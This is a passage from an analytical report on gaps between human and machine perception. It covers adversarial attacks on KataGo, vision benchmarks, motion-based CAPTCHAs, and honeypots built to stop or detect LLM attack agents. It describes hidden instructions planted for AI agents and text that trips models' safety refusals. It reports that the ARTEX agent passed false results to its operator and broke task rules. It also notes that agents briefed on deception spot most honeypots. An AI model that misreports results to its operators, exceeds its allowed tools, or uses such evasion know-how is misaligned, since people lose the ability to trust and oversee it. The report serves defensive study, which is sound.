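If self-play is to blame, the problem is arguably KataGo's lack of practice rather than how it perceives the board. Some evidence supports this. In games decided by the passing trick, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly while KataGo's was badly wrong, so networks can learn to judge such positions. Training on a particular attack also protects against it and takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully.

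Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failures. Robots that moved at random or lay limp must also have been unfamiliar to the runner, but they beat it less than 1% of the time. They won 30% to 50% of the goalkeeping contests, so lack of practice may explain more of the failures there. In Go, crude strategies such as playing random moves along the edge had little success once KataGo could no longer pass early. People rarely encounter ring-shaped groups either, but they can apply the ordinary rule about liberties to a group of any shape.

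The nine-round experiment is better evidence against the objection than the usual reply, which is that KataGo still had this weakness after reaching superhuman strength. A program earns its average strength in games where rings hardly ever occur, so that strength is weak evidence of how well it judges them. In the experiment, the program practised against one ring attack after another and still lost to rings that differed mainly in the stones inside, a difference that barely matters to a person. It had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning that any ring can run out of liberties.

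A lack of suitable practice may therefore cause the perception gap, rather than being a rival explanation for the agent's errors. A classifier's response to faint speckle likewise comes from its training.

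## What can people see that current models miss, and can it keep agents out?

A novice Go player can recognise that a ring of stones is in danger when KataGo can't, which makes the ring a human-only pattern. Ordinary pictures and videos contain many more such patterns. Researchers collect them in benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Website owners build them into puzzles that are supposed to let people in and keep programs out.

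### How well models see

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It included only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that couldn't be answered from the wording alone. In the results published in November, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions but only 27.5% of those on counting.

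These figures can make the model look more accurate than it is, because a question counted as solved if any of three tries was right. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on a single try could be anywhere from 21.9%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 65.6%, if it got each one right all three times.

The figures also understate the model's performance on everyday pictures, because the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the researchers then remove 900 that it always gets right. It will score 50% on the remaining 100, although it got only 5% of the original set wrong. Su and colleagues warn against treating their scores as everyday error rates.

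In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues) compared GPT-6 Astra and five other systems with people and specialised programs on 55 existing benchmarks.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Reasoning about positions in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
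| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Recognising what a picture shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |

The same model scored 82.7 on counting here and 27.5% on HumanSightBench. The removal of easy questions may not explain the whole gap, since the questions also differ in other ways, but neither score alone shows how well the model counts. Rasheed and colleagues also favoured difficult benchmarks, so even their figures probably understate its everyday performance.

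People solve some visual problems by looking back at a picture repeatedly. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 such tasks, including following a tangled rope past a series of labels and counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 pictures, taking about half a minute for each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%.

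Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per picture rose almost a hundredfold. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs reached 24.7% to 50.6%, but they took 12 to 15 minutes per picture and often failed to notice when a program had analyzed the picture incorrectly.

ActiveVision's results date from July 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra. On a small set of line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 84%, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least some kinds of tracing are no longer a dependable weakness.

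A deceiver needs errors that are predictable as well as frequent. On ActiveVision, models undercounted, and they missed a larger share as pictures grew more crowded. When asked to find differences between two panels, they usually reported none. Different models can make the same mistake. In one example from Su and colleagues, four models all read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. The same models all described a fox glancing left as looking at the viewer. A hurried person might also correct "cirto" without noticing, so the fox is the clearer example of a perception gap. Su and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common shared errors are.

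### Why the old puzzles stopped working

The main practical use of human-only patterns is the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *COGNITION* that more than 10 million commercial websites use CAPTCHAs. Sites use them to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk, posting spam or copying content.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) traces how older CAPTCHAs failed. The first showed warped letters, which neural networks learned to read more accurately than people. Designers then asked visitors to click on every traffic light or crossing in a grid of photographs, but larger vision models learned to recognise the objects. Logic puzzles came next. In one called Bingo, the visitor swaps two icons to complete a row, and leading models now solve it 80% to 90% of the time.

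Wang and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA from real websites and artificial test sets. The models reliably passed puzzles that only required recognising something, at about the speed and cost of a person. They struggled to click on an exact point, to click on objects in the right order and to count in a cluttered picture. When the researchers redesigned an animal-recognition puzzle to require precise pointing and counting as well, the success rate of the best models fell from over 95% to zero.

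Making puzzles harder can also cause people to fail them. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, gave existing puzzles to 23 people, with a minute for each attempt. Only 30% passed the picture puzzles on their first attempt, and 22% passed the reasoning puzzles. A useful replacement has to be easy for people, so designers have looked for tasks that human vision does without effort.

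### Words made of movement

One such ability is grouping things that move together. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, used it to make videos of words and objects out of random dots. Imagine two sheets of black and white static, one sliding up and the other sliding down, and a fixed stencil in the shape of a letter. Inside the stencil the viewer sees one sheet, and outside it the other. If N₁ and N₂ are the two sheets and *v* is their speed, the colour of the pixel at (*x*, *y*) in frame *t* is

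N₁(*x*, *y* + *vt*) inside the letter, and N₂(*x*, *y* − *vt*) outside it.

People can see the letter only while the sheets move. If the video pauses, the letter disappears because both sheets are equally random. Any given frame of static is just as likely with a stencil of an A as with a stencil of a B, so one frame doesn't change the probability of any letter. On Skyrms's measure, the frame carries log₂(1), or zero, bits of information about the letter. This holds only if every pixel is random and independent. Dots several pixels wide might leave a faint trace where the edge of the stencil cuts them off.

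Six people identified about 98% of the 451 videos, while every model scored zero. Some models from the Qwen family answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. When the researchers made the movement visible as marks in still pictures, GPT-4o's score rose to 59%, so it could recognise many of the shapes once it no longer had to combine frames. Training two models on 400 of the videos didn't raise their scores above zero, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the only problem.

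Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, turned the idea into a CAPTCHA in September 2026. Each puzzle is a three-second looping video with six possible answers. The benchmark has 600 puzzles, 200 at each of three levels:

- Four letters or digits, whose dots drift in one direction while the background drifts in the other.
- A rotating three-dimensional object, such as a car or a planter, made of dots on a similar moving background.
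- A human action, shown by a few points of light on a moving body, among other drifting points.

Thirty people each tried 60 of the puzzles and got 99.6% right. The researchers then ran ten models through Browser Use, software that lets a model operate a web browser. The best, GPT-5.4, got 16.8%, and guessing would give 16.7%. With OpenAI's own computer-control tools, the same model reached 20.8%. On 600 puzzles, guessing would usually score within three percentage points of 16.7%, so GPT-5.4 may have a slight ability to solve them. But 20.8% was the highest score from 13 combinations of model and software, and the highest of 13 scores from guessing would also tend to be above 16.7%.

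To check that the agents could handle the web page and the answer format, the researchers removed only the moving background. The dots that formed a letter then stood out in every frame.

| Best browser agent | With moving background | Without background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters and digits | 17.0% | 100.0% |
| Rotating objects | 17.0% | 75.5% |
| Human actions | 20.5% | 29.5% |

The moving background explains all of the models' difficulty with letters, most of it with objects, and little of it with human actions. People can recognise someone walking from a few moving points, but models mostly can't, even when nothing else is on the screen.

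### Did the agents receive the movement?

The browser agents worked from screenshots. An agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds doesn't capture the movement, so it would fail no matter how well it could interpret video. People fail under similar conditions. When Upadhyay and colleagues slowed their videos to one frame a second, human accuracy fell from about 96% to zero.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models ten frames a second directly, without a browser. The best result was 20.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. This is stronger evidence of a difference in perception, but people still had better input, at 30 frames a second. In Upadhyay and colleagues' test, people identified only 59% of the videos at ten frames a second. The puzzles were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap at equal frame rates would be smaller than 99.6% against 20.9%. It would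 still be large, and the models in the earlier study scored zero even at 30 frames a second.

The models in the September test included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the leading models of December 2026. Rasheed and colleagues' video results for GPT-6 Astra don't show whether it would do better on that test, because a single frame of an ordinary video is often enough to find the answer, a shortcut the moving dots were designed to remove.

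An agent that perceives nothing can pass a six-option puzzle one time in six by guessing, and 52% of the time if the website allows four attempts. Requiring three correct answers in a row cuts its chance to about 0.5%, while a person who is right 99.6% of the time still passes 98.8% of the time. The motion puzzle could therefore keep agents out, but only if visitors tolerate several rounds.

### Illusions, keyboard art, overlapping voices and jigsaws

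Ding and colleagues hid a word or a familiar object in a computer-generated scene. For example, the trees of a forest might also form the outline of a word. The visitor chooses among four descriptions. Of 23 people, 20 passed on their first attempt. Most of those who failed recognised a television character but didn't know its name. Ding and colleagues accept that age and culture affect the results, and suggest using common subjects such as fruit and landscapes.

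Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, tested strings of 7 to 15 characters drawn as ASCII art, in which many small keyboard characters form each large letter. Almost no model read a whole string correctly, whether it received the characters as text or as a picture. Chong suspects that tokenisation causes the failures with text. A vertical stroke might consist of one "|" on each line, but the tokeniser joins each "|" to neighbouring characters. The stroke then reaches the model as unrelated tokens in one long sequence, and the vertical alignment is lost. With pictures, the model may respond to the edges of the small characters and miss the large shape, much as networks favoured elephant skin over the outline of a cat. Chong expects further training to overcome the difficulty.

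Chong also tested whether models can follow one voice among several by playing them a spoken question with two other voices in the background. The best model chose the right answer from five options 48% of the time. It scored only 75% with clear speech, so the extra voices lowered its score by 27 points.

Liu and colleagues built 27 kinds of interactive puzzle, including jigsaws, folding boxes, subway routes, illusions and moving dots. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking about half a minute on each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

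| Design | People | Best model or agent | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving dots | 99.6% | 20.8% in a browser | 16.7% |
| Hidden figures | 87% on first attempt | 0% | 25% |
| Interactive puzzles | 98.8% | 5.9% | Varies |
| ASCII art | Not measured | 0.16% | Near 0% |
| Overlapping voices | Not measured | 48% | 20% |

The lack of human results matters most for ASCII art, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who reads each character correctly 98% of the time would get an entire 11-character string right only 80% of the time.

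The interactive puzzles measure more than perception. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right part of the page but clicked "Submit" without dragging any pieces. Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash failed at least 70% of a trial set, which partly explains that model's low score. This selection affects the other models' scores less, although models often share weaknesses.

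Liu and colleagues argue that their puzzles make attacks too expensive, since running GPT-5.2 on them cost more than $3,100. But running Gemini 3 Flash on them cost $6.50 in total, and it solved 3.2%. That is a little over one cent per attempt and about 40 cents per success, which an attacker might pay if each account is worth more to them. Limits on repeated attempts would do more to stop such an attacker than the cost of running the model.

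### Shut out or deceived?

A puzzle excludes a model if the model can't find the answer. It deceives the model only if the model confidently gives the wrong answer that the designer planned. Scores on a multiple-choice test help distinguish the two. A model that perceives nothing useful should score near chance, while a deceived model should score below chance because it tends to pick the planned wrong answer.

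By this standard, the motion CAPTCHA excludes agents without deceiving them. Seven of the ten browser agents scored exactly 13.5% on the moving letters, slightly below chance. This could happen if they all chose the same position in the list of answers when they couldn't make out the letters. That choice would be predictable, but the designers didn't plan it, and the agent need not believe the answer. Nobody planned the Qwen models' "coffee cup" mistake either.

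Ding and colleagues' illusions come much closer to deception. One of the four answer options for each picture describes the surface scene at length, for example as a vast forest full of birds. The designers expected models to choose this option, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for all 30 pictures. Random guessing would miss the right answer on all 30 only about once in 5,600 tests. The models made the same choices on a second attempt, and with or without step-by-step reasoning, so their interpretation of each picture was probably stable.

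However, the trick depends partly on wording. The question asks for the "true and detailed" answer, and models tend to choose long descriptions. A version with four equally long options would show how much the picture contributes. The forest is also really in the picture, so the model describes it correctly, and its only mistake is treating it as the answer.

The models in that test are also old, and 30 pictures are too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. HumanSightBench provides a little evidence from a newer model. People saw a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes, while GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once. Like the fox, the panda is a hand-picked example, so it shows that hidden figures can still mislead a current model, but not how often they do.

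A wrong answer designed to attract programs is more useful to a website than an ordinary failure. People who misclick or give up may choose any option, so a visitor who repeatedly picks the long description of the forest is probably a program. The site can then block the visitor or, as with decoys for AI intruders, let it continue and watch what it does. People who don't recognise the hidden figure may also choose the forest, so a site that acts on a single answer would sometimes mistake a person for a program.

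### People who fail the test

The high human pass rates come from people who could see the pictures. A blind visitor can't solve any of the visual puzzles, and a screen reader can't describe the picture without giving the answer away. Dragging jigsaw pieces is hard for someone with a tremor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can place a heavier burden on disabled people and call for alternatives in other forms.

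Websites usually offer an audio puzzle as the alternative, and an agent can request it too. A site with a nearly perfect motion puzzle and an audio puzzle that models pass 48% of the time is therefore only as secure as the audio puzzle. Chong adds that overlapping voices are especially hard for people listening in a second language, so making the audio harder would shut out more of the people it is meant to help.

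A CAPTCHA also stops both a spammer's agent and one that a disabled person uses to book a train ticket, because it can't distinguish between them. Even a puzzle that only people can solve does not stop an agent whose owner can pay a person to solve it. Wang and colleagues report that commercial CAPTCHA-solving services have begun to combine models with paid human workers.

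## Can defenders deceive AI attackers?

A CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out, whereas a honeypot lets an intruder in and misleads it about what it has found. Defenders also plant canary credentials, passwords or keys that give no real access but trigger an alert when used. Some intruders are now language-model agents. Roh, Ryu and colleagues report in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) that criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

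### How an intruder pictures a network

An intruder learns about a network by sending requests and reading the replies. A server may reply with a banner, a line naming its software and version, and an old version suggests known flaws. An error message may reveal a database behind a login page, and a file listing may include "passwords.txt". In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) describe an AI agent's attack as a loop in which the agent plans an action, carries it out, reads the response and plans again. The agent has to read the responses to continue, so whoever runs the server controls part of the agent's input.

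A human intruder reads much of the same text as an AI agent, but through a terminal or browser that doesn't display control codes or comments. People also tend to follow one lead at a time, while an agent can follow several at once and compare far more records. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, warns that this can help an agent pick out decoys that don't match their surroundings. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) point out that experienced people can also recognize a decoy when a tool they installed has vanished since their last visit. An agent can notice this only if its software keeps records between sessions.

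An older attack program that follows a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy once it has selected it, but an agent can weigh signs of deception and move on, according to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026).

### Text that stops an agent but not a person

Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a program that runs decoy services alongside a computer's real ones. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a web login page with a deliberate flaw. When an AI agent exploits a decoy, the reply includes instructions that a person's screen doesn't display. These instructions either draw the agent into an endless, pointless task or lead it to open its own machine to the defender. In more than 95% of tests against agents built on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the attack failed and the sabotage worked.

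In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used planted text to detect agents instead of stopping them. Their fake server gave visitors instructions that required understanding language. An ordinary attack script can't follow them, and a person needs several seconds to read them and type an answer, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents, or roughly one in a million. One of the eight often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands and was probably a person who had followed the instructions. The count also predates ARTEX by more than a year, so it is weak evidence of how common such agents are now.

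*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes other defences, which exploit models' biases, limited memory and way of splitting text into tokens. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that these defences protected all eleven machines in the test, and that most of the defences needed no planted instructions.

Traps that work even when an agent ignores instructions it finds in data may matter more as developers train models to reject such instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built traps of this kind in *Say Shibboleth*. In one example, a fake service releases credentials only to a visitor who first writes a description of a planned change. Models differ in how they write such descriptions. The researchers used the writing, together with any model name the agent gave, to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents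 told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify them. The request misleads the agent only about the purpose of the description, and it could mislead a person in the same way.

Some planted text works by triggering a model's safety rules. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested a short passage on a sensitive subject, placed inside a decoy password. An agent that read it often refused to continue, or its provider cut it off. In 152 runs across five models, the share in which the agent completed any attack fell from 91% to 15%. A person might find the passage strange but could carry on. The effect depended heavily on the model, because a subject that stopped one company's models didn't necessarily stop another's.

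The comparison runs in that study had no decoys, so the difference between 91% and 15% could come from the text, the decoy or both. But in a later study by the same company, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents reached at least one goal in 70 of 71 runs with only ordinary decoys. The text therefore probably caused most of the difference in the earlier study.

### Decoys that could fool anyone

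Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) explains that canaries, which are ordinary decoys, work because they exploit an attacker's objectives. A person or program seeking access to a company's cloud account has a reason to try any cloud key it finds, so this kind of decoy doesn't depend on how the attacker reads text.

Such decoys can take up most of an agent's effort. In the experiments in *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), language-model attackers spent 88% to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. Decoys also give early warning. Tracebit (2026) ran 951 attacks with ten models and reports that in 95.9% of them, canaries alerted the defender before the attack succeeded. The median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

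Defenders can also make real assets look fake. In the later Tracebit study, researchers planted a false security report that described real targets as canaries. With four of the seven models, agents reached a goal in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents accepted the report and stopped early. A human intruder might well have believed it too.

The other three models were harder to mislead. When the researchers combined all nine techniques, the first four models never reached a goal in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra still did so in 8 of 10. Tracebit says more capable models are generally harder to deceive. This finding doesn't favour decoys, although Tracebit sells them and has an interest in results that do.

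### Moving the attack to a copy

Roh and colleagues tested a defence that doesn't need the agent to prefer a decoy to the real target. Before an attack, one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 reads a web application's code and predicts where attackers will strike, and another designs fake pages, endpoints and credentials. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a predicted weak spot, a router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. A working attack then succeeds on the copy and leaves the original intact.

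The researchers compared three conditions, which were no honeypot, this planned honeypot, and an augmented version in which a model added new decoys during the attack and the router had extra rules. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each task was a web application with a real, previously published flaw that the attacker had to find for itself. The table shows in how many tasks the attacker compromised the real application.

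| Attacker and tasks | No honeypot | Planned | Augmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's first 40 runs against the planned honeypot don't count, mostly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. The planned honeypot produced nearly all of the defence's effect, and the difference between it and the augmented version could easily be chance. The Opus tasks are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers developed the defence on them and Opus also planned it. Each task also had only one counted run per condition.

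With either honeypot in place, ARTEX successfully exploited flaws in the copy, rather than the real application, in 61 of 120 tasks. The router usually had little time to act. On the new tasks, it identified ARTEX after a median of five requests and 20 seconds. The planning model found the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the original tasks. In the other 17, the defence depended on the agent touching a decoy or another predicted weak spot before it reached the real flaw.

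Bait mattered less than the name "honeypot" suggests. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs against the planned version, the agent was exposed 28 times by attacking a predicted weak spot and 23 times by a fake page or endpoint. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the visitor once it was exposed, which might have protected the application just as well. In the tests, the router could also treat all the attacker's traffic as coming from one visitor, but on the open internet an attacker could change its apparent identity and start again.

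ARTEX also passed false results to its operator. In 30 of the 120 tasks it reported a planted secret as genuine, 20 times without having broken into anything. In five of those reports it correctly called another item a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers differed in model, software and instructions, and the researchers collected their answers differently, so it is unclear why their results differed.

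### Decoys on a system with nothing left to steal

Roh and colleagues compared their decoys with no defence. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, added the missing control, an equally well-secured system without decoys. A language-model agent had to export the records from a small artificial records service with one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that revealed the real access key.

In a preliminary test, Ghifiardi left the weakness in place and put a fake backup file and a fake internal service beside it. In both sessions with these decoys, the agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records after six requests. Once it had a working key, it had no reason to explore further.

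The main experiment put the bait where the real key had been. It used a small model with 4 billion parameters in 60 sessions, 20 for each version of the service.

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the weakness prevented every theft, and the canary still identified the attacker and triggered a block in 19 sessions. Ghifiardi concludes that repairs prevent theft and decoys add fast detection. That conclusion fits this service, but the design guaranteed part of it, because no decoy could have reduced thefts further once the repair had stopped them all. An experiment that left a second, unknown flaw in the service would better test whether decoys also prevent theft. Roh and colleagues' tasks are closer to that situation.

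Small models also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, a group of agents sent all 90 of its export requests to an address that didn't exist.

### Agents that expect a trap

Most of these attackers had no particular knowledge of honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues gave three publicly available models the same tools and networks, and varied only the written briefing. Agents with an ordinary briefing recognised 19% of the honeypots. Agents briefed on deception recognised 97%, and mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

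Signs of deception appeared about equally often in both groups, so the unbriefed agents failed because they didn't recognize what the signs meant, not because the deception was better hidden from them. A paragraph of advice nearly eliminated this failure.

The 97% figure applies to well-known, freely available honeypots, which the briefing covered. A decoy built for one company might be harder to recognise. Roh and colleagues' defence worked even though they had told the attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but those attackers had no specific training in spotting honeypots.

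### People and agents on the same decoys

A decoy that fools AI agents may also fool people. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton at the security company Horizon3.ai, which summarises it in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). They gave 21 models 174 questions based on file listings, web traffic and similar material, and asked which lines were worth attacking. They compared the models' answers with those that 47 people had given to the same test in an earlier study.

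The models chose planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Even the lowest rate for any model, 61%, was well above the human average. But the models also chose real weaknesses more often, 77.6% of the time compared with 44%. If the two rates are comparable, neither group was good at telling traps from real weaknesses, since models chose both about equally often and people chose real weaknesses only slightly more often. Much of the difference between models and people may come from the models marking almost any line. Comparing how often each group marked harmless lines would help to check this.

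Models often called something a trap in their reasoning and then chose it anyway, in 73% of such cases. This looks like a failure, but it can be a sensible choice. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues suggest that an attacker will continue as long as

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the perceived chance of reaching the asset, *q* is how genuine and useful it seems, *V* is its value and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is only 0.1. The left-hand side is then 5, so the attempt is worth making at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 10. Marking a line in a questionnaire costs nothing, and an extra request costs an agent very little. An intruder who fears getting caught has more reason to hold back.

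Decoys also have a limited effect on agents, because an agent can make another attempt with little effort. In the human study, deception made people 22% less likely to find a real weakness. Models showed no significant reduction, because they could choose both the bait and the real target. *Hacking the Hackers* therefore recommends using decoys to detect agents and advises against relying on them to draw agents away from real assets.

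hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory. The post also points to a conflict with a Tracebit experiment in which merely telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar effect in an earlier study of 130 professional security testers. Those who knew that deception was possible made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. On this point, people and agents seem to behave alike.

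No one seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would put people and agents on the same live network, with the same goal, tools, briefing and time limit. It would randomly assign both groups to versions with and without decoys, and give false steps the same consequences for both. It would also need to include several models and attack frameworks, run each more than once, and record how often each group touched harmless files.

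Until someone does, little of the protection in the November experiments can count as evidence of a human-machine gap. Removing a leaked key also stops a human thief, and a person sent to a working copy of an application might not notice the switch either. The gap is much clearer when defenders hide instructions or trigger a model's safety rules, because the same text would not stop a person. But those methods also depend most on the particular model, and newer models may resist them.

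### When legitimate agents take the bait

Honeypots rely on legitimate users never touching a fake asset, but Ghifiardi found an exception. Although a legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, it visited the debugging page, used the planted key instead and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent read the bait but didn't use it.

Planted text that makes a model refuse to work could stop a company's own assistant during a repair. A person maintaining a system usually opens only the file they need, but an agent asked to diagnose a fault may read everything it can reach. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, but this doesn't protect a customer or supplier whose agent runs on one of those models. Mantis reduces the risk by planting instructions only after a visitor has exploited a decoy.

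Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms with a simple program that followed links around each site. The router never classified the program as an attacker in 117 runs, but the program didn't log in, search or upload anything, as a real customer's agent might. A mistake would also be hard for the customer to notice, because the router never sends a visitor back to the real application. The customer's agent could place an order on the copy and report that it had gone through. Ghifiardi's system instead blocks a suspected client for 15 minutes, so a legitimate agent gets an error that its owner can investigate.

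## How long does a deception last, and can training close the gap?

The traps that stopped some AI attackers worked less well on more capable models. Other deceptions can also become less effective, because operators can change the target system once they suspect someone is exploiting it. The deception then lasts only if the deceiver can adapt or the change does not close the underlying gap.

### Four possible responses

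The most direct response is to retrain the model on the deceptive pattern with the correct label. This often works against that pattern, as it did with RAND's radar reflectors and the "gift" attack on KataGo, but it protects against little else. A newly trained adversary still won most of its games against the retrained KataGo. Someone also has to notice the deception before retraining can begin, and by then one success may have been enough, for example if an agent has already sent a private key to a thief.

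The owner can instead clean the input, for example by blurring, compressing or redrawing each picture before the model receives it. This can destroy a faint pattern even if nobody has identified it.

Another option is to add a second sensor or model. If a pattern fools an ordinary camera system 50% of the time and an infrared system 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, it fools both 10% of the time. Two image classifiers offer less protection because they tend to learn the same fragile features and fail on the same pictures.

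The most ambitious response is to train the model to resist a whole class of changes, including ones no attacker has tried. The main method is adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues express this as one optimisation problem inside another:

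min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with | δᵢ | ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for a picture and *y* for its correct label. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer part represents the training. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given picture, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses.

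Nobody can check every possible change, so in practice a strong attack takes the place of the inner maximum:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture using the network's current parameters, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the updated network.

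Adversarial training has to generate new examples each time because the network soon learns to resist the old ones. If the attacks used in training are weak, the network can end up resisting little else. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on a small CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a method that needs less computation reached 40% robust accuracy, compared with 47% for ten-step training. At a budget of 16, its robust accuracy fell to zero, while ten-step training reached 22%.

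As a made-up example, suppose a cat's ears add 1.0 to a network's score for "cat", a faint regularity in the fur adds 0.2, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.3. Under attack, the ears still add at least 0.7, but the fur can subtract 0.1. This kind of training therefore cuts the weight on the fur pattern to zero, much as Elimadi's small networks dropped their weak features. The network becomes harder to fool, but it loses a clue that would have helped it recognise a cat whose ears are hidden.

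### What it costs and what it achieves

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that using a ten-step attack on the training pictures multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. Their best CIFAR-10 network also needed 300 million artificial pictures, while the original training set has 50,000. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

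Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models in the RobustBench ranking with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each image dataset and the accuracy of the best ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Pictures | Budget (0–255 scale) | Robust model, under attack | Robust model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
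| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns overstate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the average drop was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that this drop is too large.

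The benefit is still large, since a standard network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is typically zero. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. Progress has since slowed, at least in the published ranking, whose newest model dates from 2024. The ranking covers image classifiers, so it gives little evidence about the multimodal models that agents use.

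A robust accuracy of 75% offers less security than it might seem, because an attacker can often choose which picture to alter. Of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the best model normally gets right, about 80% survive the attack. If an attacker with full access to the model has ten such pictures, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one can be made to fool the model is

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

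The true robust accuracy may also be lower than the published figure. The ranking uses AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and a better attack might succeed where all four fail.

### Changes outside the budget

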